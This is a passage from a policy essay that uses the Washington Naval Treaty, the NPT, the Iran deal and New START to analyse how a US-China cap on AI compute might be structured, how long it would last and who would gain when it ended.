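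Kato, an admiral and the serving navy minister, had championed the building programme he now gave up, but he had concluded that Japan could not pay for it. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, from Japan's archives, gives the financial burden and cooperation with the United States as his reasons for accepting. In return, Article XIX barred the three powers from building new bases or strengthening existing ones on many of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. Hughes conceded this partly because he thought Congress would never pay for such bases in peacetime. Without them, the American fleet would struggle to fight in Japanese waters, so Japan ended up dominant in the western Pacific despite having the smaller navy.

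The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty therefore capped both the total and the largest unit, as a compute treaty might. The United States scrapped or cancelled 30 ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17, for a total of 70.

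The treaty put no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Navies soon began competing to build cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons, the largest allowed, much as developers might put their effort into inference if a treaty capped only training. Navies also exploited the treaty's definition of a ton, which left out reserve water for the boilers. British designers used that water as protection against torpedoes without having to count its weight.

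### Resentment, withdrawal and a new race

Many Japanese officers saw the ratio as an insult. Their leader was another admiral, Kato Kanji, who had opposed the treaty as a member of the delegation. In *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, Asada (1993) used Japanese naval records to trace how opposition grew through the 1920s, especially in the Naval General Staff, which planned for war.

A conference in London in 1930 extended the limits to smaller ships. Japan again asked for 70% and got roughly that overall, but only 60% in heavy cruisers, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. In a newspaper report that American diplomats sent to the State Department, Kato Kanji, by then chief of the Naval Staff, argued that Japan had already surrendered parity and that 70% was the "minimum compatible with national security". When the government signed anyway, he tried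 to appeal to the emperor. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes how, over the next few years, officers assassinated several politicians they considered weak and supporters of the treaty lost their posts.

In November 1934 Japan's ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, told an audience in Philadelphia that the Washington Treaty's ratio was inappropriate and that all navies should have a common upper limit, according to a report in Papers Past's *No Ratios*. The other powers refused Japan's request for an equal ceiling, and on 29 December Japan gave formal notice that it would leave the treaty. Saito added in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". Senior Japanese officers had already sent the news joyfully to the fleet by wireless, according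 to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934).

Hull (1934) gave the American reply the same day in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, arguing that countries were entitled to equal security but not to equal armaments, since their defensive needs differed. American officials could make the same argument about compute, but they would then have to explain why the United States needs ten times as much of it as China.

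Japan remained bound for two more years, until the end of 1936. In November 1937 it secretly began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, and a sister ship followed. Britain, France and the United States had meanwhile signed a new treaty without Japan, and they kept to the 35,000-ton limit until 1938. The United States then built much faster than Japan. By the end of 1944 it had completed ten new battleships to Japan's two, and a far larger fleet of aircraft carriers.

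### What the naval treaty shows about each fear

Americans who oppose an AI treaty cite Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaties as a warning. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that years of planning had left the other navies organised around limits that Japan no longer recognised. This is partly right. The 35,000-ton limit held back American and British designers for about eighteen months after it stopped binding Japan, and the ban on Pacific bases left Guam and the Philippines hard to defend in 1941.

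But Japan lost the race it started, because American shipyards and steelworks could build so much more. Japanese planners put their fleet at about 70% of American strength in late 1941 and expected it to fall to about 30% by 1944. That forecast gave them a reason to attack early, as the commitment models predict for a declining country. Comparing stocks can also be misleading, since Japan was at its strongest relative to the United States just before the new American ships arrived.

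Today, the United States and its allies resemble the America of 1937 if chips are the main limit on how fast a country can expand after a cap, but China does if the main limits are electricity and construction.

The treaty also gives some support to the Chinese fear of lock-in. It limited Japan to 60% of the American fleet for over 13 years, and Japan's request for equality failed. Yet the ratio was better for Japan than a race would have been. Yamamoto Isoroku, the admiral who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had seen American car factories and oilfields. He regarded the treaty as a restriction on the other side, because he thought Japan could not reach 60% by competing.

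Japan left the Washington System anyway. In *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, Fatton (2017) argues that leaving made sense for the navy as an institution, and that the real failure was a political system that let the navy decide. A treaty can therefore serve the weaker country's interests and still collapse because people there find it humiliating.

 

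China may be especially sensitive to such humiliation. In *MAD problem*, Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes Chinese strategists as generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. Chinese officials also remember the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century and are wary of deals that might fix China in second place. Grandfathering existing compute would set a ratio of about 10:1, much more unequal than the 5:3 that offended Japanese officers.

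### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has two classes of member instead of a ratio. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967, including China, may keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any, and they accept inspections.

The weaker class received two promises in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. But it sets no deadline, and the world's stock of warheads rose from about 38,000 in 1970, when the treaty took effect, to about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to around 12,000. India, which never joined, still calls the treaty discriminatory.

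The hosts of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* raised the treaty as a possible model for AI. The United States and China would probably both belong to the upper class, with all other countries below them. MIRI's draft has some of this structure, since the two countries govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting other countries with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

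If Washington instead offered China a place in the lower class, the equivalent promises would be access to American chips or models for civilian use and an eventual reduction in American compute. China would have reason to doubt both. It would immediately give up its chance to catch up, in return for reductions that the United States could postpone indefinitely, as the nuclear powers have done.

Some American analysts reject both the naval and the nuclear comparison. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that it is a mistake to count and cap AI like a weapon, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries therefore compete over factories, talent and compute. This objection is stronger against a cap on total chips, which would restrict hospitals and banks as well as armies, than against a limit on the few largest training runs.

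### Matching ceilings to beliefs about a breakout

A government's preferred ceiling should depend on whether it expects to win a breakout, and when. Suppose that winning means being first to reach 30 million chips. Then

years to win = (30 million − chips when the cap ends) / chips added per year

Suppose the United States has 10 million chips and can add 5 million a year, so it needs four years to reach 30 million. If China can add only 2 million a year, it gets there later whether its ceiling was 10 million or 2 million. If it can add 10 million a year, it gets there first, in two years from the higher ceiling or 2.8 from the lower one. China's ceiling decides the winner only if China can add between 5 and 7 million chips a year. Outside that range, how fast each country can add chips matters more than the ratio of ceilings that negotiators would argue over.

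An early breakout means one in the first few years of a cap, and a late breakout means one after both countries have had time to build factories and power stations. The table shows what expecting each one implies.

| What a government expects | Ceiling it should want | Other terms it should want |
|---|---|---|
| It would win early but lose late | Grandfathered, if it is ahead | Limits on the rival's chip factories and power supply |
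| It would lose early but win late | Equal, or converging on equality | Freedom to build factories and power stations |
| It would win at any time | None, or one it can easily leave | No limits on its own production |
| It would lose at any time | The best ratio available, even an unequal one | Strict limits on production and a treaty that is hard to leave |
| Nobody would win, because a race ends in disaster | A low limit on dangerous runs, equal for both | Strong inspection, whatever it does to the ratio |

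Neither government has published its expectations about a breakout, so we can only infer which row fits each one. Trump's emphasis on winning and staying ahead is consistent with a belief that the United States would win a breakout whenever it happened. American critics who fear how fast China can build fit the first row. By that logic, they should want grandfathered ceilings and limits on Chinese factories. Yet most reject a cap altogether, perhaps because they doubt that China would accept such terms or keep to them.

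Export policy offers firmer evidence, though it concerns sales rather than treaty limits. Phillips-Robins and Tan recount that until 2022 Washington generally aimed to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. The Biden administration then sought to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and steadily tightened its restrictions on chipmaking equipment. A government that fears losing in the long run should want equipment controls, because they slow the rival's factories as well as its purchases. Moolenaar's proposed floor of ten to one would amount to grandfathering if a treaty adopted it.

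China's call for "equal rules" is only weak evidence that it expects to win late, because any country that is behind has reason to ask for equality. Japan demanded a common upper limit on navies in 1934, when officers such as Yamamoto knew that the United States could outbuild it. China's response to a proposed limit on new chip factories would be better evidence of what it expects. A government that expected to win late would have to refuse. One that expected to lose, whether early or late, should accept, provided that the limit also applied to the factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States that supply its rival.

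## How long a cap lasts and who gains when it ends

When a cap ends, one country may own more chips at first, while the other may be able to add them faster in the years that follow. Chinese critics of a freeze have most reason to fear the initial gap, since the United States would still own several times as many chips on the day it left the treaty. American critics mostly fear that China would add chips faster afterward, and both groups can be right about the same treaty.

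### When the stocks would cross

If both countries add chips at a steady rate after the cap ends, then

years until the stocks are equal = (leader's stock − follower's stock) / (follower's yearly additions − leader's yearly additions)

There is a crossover only if the follower adds more chips each year than the leader. Otherwise the gap stays the same or widens.

Suppose a freeze holds the United States at 10 million chips and China at 2 million, and that after it ends China can add 5 million a year and the United States 3 million. The gap of 8 million then shrinks by 2 million a year, so the countries draw level after four years, with 22 million chips each. If the treaty had instead set an equal ceiling and China had climbed to 6 million by the end, they would draw level after two years. If China had reached 10 million, it would pull ahead at once.

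The United States would still gain a lot from those four years. It would have more chips running throughout, and China would need another four years after the crossover to match the total computing the United States had done since the cap ended. A freeze that ends this way is bad for China if the race is settled within a year or two, and bad for the United States if it takes ten. Growth in output would bring the crossover forward, to the third year if both countries' yearly additions rose by half every year.

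### What 2026 chip output implies

China would not overtake the US with the chip output reported for 2026. A freeze at the end-of-2025 stocks would hold the US at 14 million H100-equivalents and China at 1.8 million. If both countries built at the rates estimated for 2026 once the freeze ended (16 million a year for the US and 880,000 for China), the gap would widen from 12 million to 27 million in the first year.

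The American fear therefore depends on Chinese chip production rising during the cap. Chinese production would have to grow about 18-fold to match 16 million a year. The table shows how long that would take if American output stayed at its 2026 level.

| Yearly growth in Chinese output | Output after a five-year cap | Years until it matches American output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 million | 16 |
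| 50% | 6.7 million | 7 |
| 100% | 28 million | 4 |

A five-year cap would be safe for the United States if Chinese output grew 50% a year, but unsafe if it doubled every year. Doubling seems unlikely in the first few years, because Epoch expects a shortage of fast memory to hold Huawei back until about 2028. Growth rates in the 2030s are very uncertain.

The type of cap would also affect how fast the factories grew. If a fifth of all chips need replacing each year, American owners under a freeze would buy 2.8 million a year instead of 16 million, and Chinese owners would buy 360,000, less than half of what Huawei already makes. Chinese chipmakers could expand only by exporting or by building factories without customers. Beijing might pay for such factories, but that would be an expensive way to prepare for a breakout. Under an equal ceiling of 14 million, Chinese factories would have legal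 customers at home for another 12 million chips, and so a good commercial reason to grow. American critics should therefore worry much more about the end of an equal ceiling than the end of a freeze.

A freeze would also hurt the companies that supply the United States, since they would lose most of their American orders. But some of the plants that make AI processors also make phone chips, as Scher and colleagues note, so part of that capacity would survive a cap and could switch back to AI processors afterwards.

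### Limits on chip factories

A treaty could restrict chip factories as well as chips. MIRI's draft includes an optional limit on yearly production, meant to prevent spare capacity "that could enable rapid breakout".

In the invented case, suppose the treaty had held both countries' output to 3 million chips a year. A new chip factory takes roughly two to four years to build. If China needed three years after the cap ended to raise its output to 5 million, the American lead would stay at 8 million chips for those three years and then shrink by 2 million a year. China would catch up after seven years instead of four, and Washington would have three years' warning from the factory construction.

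For this to work, the limit has to cover a factory's capacity as well as its output. Otherwise a country could build a large plant, run it slowly during the treaty and speed it up when the treaty ended. Inspectors would have to count machines, especially those for fast memory and for packaging, the step that joins memory to processors.

Feith thinks chipmaking equipment may be the most important export-control issue because it keeps producing chips after a treaty ends. Finished chips would increase the stock China holds when the treaty ends, but they would not speed up its factories. Washington could therefore address part of China's complaint about stocks by supplying finished chips, while adding little to its own worry about how fast China could build more.

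### Fixed terms and the Iran deal

With a fixed term, both countries know when the limits will end. This limits how long a freeze can hold China back, but it doesn't narrow the gap that remains on the last day. A short term helps the United States by giving Chinese chipmakers less time to grow, but a known end date also lets Beijing plan its factories around it.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal also had to cover both a stock and a building rate. Iran's enriched uranium was the stock, and the centrifuges that enriched it were the factories. The deal limited Iran to about 5,000 working centrifuges for ten years and to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for 15. Inspectors would monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mines and mills for 25. The aim was to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal.

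Critics attacked the deal's expiry dates before it was final. In March 2015 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress that Iran could wait about a decade for the restrictions to lapse and then legally build an enormous enrichment industry. The final deal let Iran start preparing after eight years, when it could begin making more advanced centrifuges as long as it left out the rotors for another two years.

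Nobody found out what Iran would have done when the limits expired, because the deal broke down first. President Trump took the United States out of it in May 2018, calling the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable". Iran exceeded the uranium limit in July 2019, and in 2021 it began enriching to 60%, close to weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. UN sanctions returned that September after Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause in the deal, a step that Iran, Russia and China called invalid. On 18 October 2025, the day the UN resolution behind the deal was due to expire, Iran declared that none of the deal's restrictions still applied.

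A compute treaty with a fixed term could fail the same way, long before it expires. An American president who expected China to win a race starting in year ten would have reason to leave in year five, as the commitment model predicts for a country losing ground. It may also have been a mistake to let the limits on Iran's centrifuges expire five years before the limit on its uranium. A compute treaty could reverse that order by keeping its limits on chip factories for some years after the ceiling on chips ends.

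### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, ran its full term. It took effect in 2011 for ten years, and the two governments used its one permitted five-year extension in 2021. Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) lists the main limits as 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers for each country.

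Inspections under the New START nuclear treaty ended well before its limits did. Russia stopped on-site inspections and data exchanges in 2023, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), although Russia and the United States both said they were still keeping to the limits. If the same happened under a compute cap, each country would enter the cap's last years with an outdated count of the other's chips.

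Moscow offered to keep to New START's limits for a while after the treaty expired. Trump answered, "If it expires, it expires", and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, argued that an extension would not have helped the United States, because the treaty left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. A long compute treaty between two countries could lose American support in the same way if a third country built up its stock of chips.

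When New START expired, Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reported that American and Russian negotiators had agreed to start new arms talks quickly and restore military contacts, while Beijing refused to take part. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that when the six months were up, the two governments were not discussing the subject.

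Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026) reports that in July Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, accused Washington of letting the treaty lapse so that it could use its "breakaway nuclear capability". Sputnik is Russian state media and Gatilov has an interest in blaming the Americans, so this is poor evidence of US motives. But both countries do have warheads in reserve. Fox News gives each of them roughly 4,000, with about 1,700 deployed, which is above the treaty's limit of 1,550 because the treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead. Either country could put more warheads on the missiles it already has without making new ones. A compute treaty that limited only chips in use would allow the same kind of rapid increase, because an owner could switch on stored chips the day it ended.

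### Renewal and permanence

New START would have needed a new agreement to continue. A treaty with automatic renewal runs for another term unless one party objects by a set date. Automatic renewal would not have kept New START in force, because Washington wanted it to end, but it helps when both governments would rather continue and one can't get a new treaty through its legislature. In the United States, that takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

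Automatic renewal of a freeze would alarm China, because it would stay locked in until it ended the freeze and took the blame. Each renewal date would give the United States a chance to look at Chinese factories and leave while its own output was still higher. At 50% growth in Chinese output, a renewal date in year five would be early enough for that, but one in year ten would be too late.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide in 1995 whether to make it permanent. Its first term was 25 years, partly because Italy and some other countries without nuclear weapons refused to commit themselves forever. Indonesia and others wanted further fixed terms, which would have let members threaten not to renew the treaty if the nuclear powers did not disarm. On 11 May the members extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers promised to finish negotiating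 a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 and to keep reducing their arsenals, and the conference called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The test ban has still not entered into force, and the zone has not been created.

Countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best means of pressure for promises that the nuclear powers only partly kept. China would be in a similar position if it accepted a permanent freeze in return for a promise of a higher limit later. A treaty that lapsed unless the higher limit took effect on time would be safer for China.

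MIRI's draft has no end date. Its members would hold a review conference every three years, but the American veto would keep China from using a review to force through a larger allowance. China's leverage would come from threatening to leave. An unlimited term doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles had one, and the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

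### Notice, and what a country may prepare

A permanent treaty usually lets a member leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The notice period is 90 days for the Chemical Weapons Convention, three months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a year for the Outer Space Treaty. North Korea showed that a notice period can give other members little warning. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed that only one day of notice remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

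MIRI's draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. That is a long time in AI, but less than it takes to build a chip factory. A country that prepared before giving notice would have its factories ready when the cap ended, and its rival could not catch up within the year. Who gains therefore depends heavily on what each country is allowed to do while the cap holds.

If a treaty limited only chips, a country could still build power stations and empty data centres, expand its factories and stockpile memory. No treaty is likely to ban power stations, because they serve the whole economy, but chip parts are easier to cover. A country might try to store processors and memory separately, so that neither counted as an AI chip, and join them after leaving the treaty. MIRI's draft would prevent this by having inspectors track both from the factory.

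The draft also has a much harsher exit rule than any Scher and colleagues found in earlier treaties. During the year of notice, the departing country must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, force. The rule would address both fears if the country obeyed, because it would leave without a large stock of chips or the means to make more quickly. But a government that had decided to race would have little reason to obey, and attacking the United States or China to force compliance could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

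They mention stronger measures that the draft leaves out. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips. New chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working. The countries could also place important data centres in third countries, as in *AI 2040*.

China fears the larger American stock of chips. If these switches worked on all chips, they would remove that advantage on the first day, and the race would then depend entirely on new production. The United States would win easily at 2026 production rates, but it might not after ten years of rapid growth in Chinese output. So the switches would reassure Washington only if the treaty also limited chip factories.

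### How long the proposals would last

Suggested lengths range from months to decades. The 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause. In a February 2026 interview, Amodei discussed a five-year mutual slowdown. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that Andrea Miotti helped write, would prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They point out that leaders could end a long halt early if they decided a shorter one was enough.

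A longer cap is better for safety but worse for American security, because it gives both researchers and Chinese factories more time. If Chinese output grew by 50% a year, it would still be less than half the present American level after five years. Even at 20% growth, it would pass that level within 20 years. A long cap also needs regular revision as methods improve, and Daley expects disputes over when those improvements have made the agreed limit obsolete.

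### Ending on evidence of safety, or in steps

Many people who want a halt would end it when the danger has passed rather than on a fixed date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait until researchers have a record of several years of solving problems in AI control and experts agree that the methods work. They would also want strong protection against misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build the more advanced systems.

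If the cap ended when the evidence justified it, rather than on a set date, neither country would know when to have its factories ready. But under a treaty that gave both governments a veto, the one that gained from the cap could keep asking for more evidence. Under a freeze, that would be the United States, and China could wait indefinitely. Under an equal ceiling, the government that expected to lose the race afterwards would be the hardest to convince. An independent scientific panel could help if its finding ended the cap automatically, though both governments might refuse to give it that power.

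Evidence of safety also wouldn't determine which country wins the race. Controllable AI would make a race less likely to end in disaster, but one country could still use it to dominate the other. Of the suggested conditions, the monitored international project does the most to reduce this risk, because it would give the countries less reason to race separately when the cap ended.

Raising the cap in steps avoids a sudden end. Suppose both countries have 10 million chips, and the United States can add 3 million a year while China can add 5 million. If the shared cap rises by 3 million a year, both can fill it and stay level. China's faster production gives it no advantage as long as the treaty holds, though its spare capacity would make breaking the treaty more tempting.

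The rule is to raise the ceiling no faster than the slower builder can fill it. The slower builder is currently China, which builds under a million chips a year, so the United States would forgo some 15 million chips a year under an equal ceiling that rose this slowly. The ceiling could rise faster if China could import chips to fill its share. *AI 2040* describes a version of this arrangement that raises a limit on AI ability instead of compute.

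### Terms that would answer each fear

| Term | Chinese fear of a lasting American lead | American fear of a Chinese breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze for five years | Shortens the lock-in but leaves the gap | Mostly answered, unless Chinese output grows very fast |
| Permanent freeze | Made worse | Answered until someone leaves |
| Equal ceiling for a fixed term | Answered, if China can get the chips | Made worse |
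| Factory limits in proportion to present output | Made worse | Answered |
| Equal factory limits that outlast the ceiling | Answered, if they leave China room to grow | Answered while they last |
| Deliveries of finished chips, without equipment | Partly answered | Little affected |
| Departing country gives up its chips and equipment | Answered on paper | Answered on paper |
| Equal ceiling that rises in steps | Answered, if China can fill each step | Answered while it lasts |

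Equal factory limits come closest to answering both the fear that a cap would freeze the US lead and the fear that it would help China catch up, and they need not be low. Suppose the ceiling on chips ended after five years, but each country agreed to add no more than 16 million a year for another ten. American owners are gaining about that many in 2026, so the United States would give up none of its present supply. China could raise its output 18-fold, but it could not overtake the United States during those ten years, because both countries would have the same annual limit and the United States would start with at least as many chips.

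The ratio would keep falling as China grew, so an American government that wanted to stay far ahead would refuse the cap. China would dislike having to let foreign inspectors into its chip factories for 15 years, and it would want the limit to cover America's foreign suppliers too.
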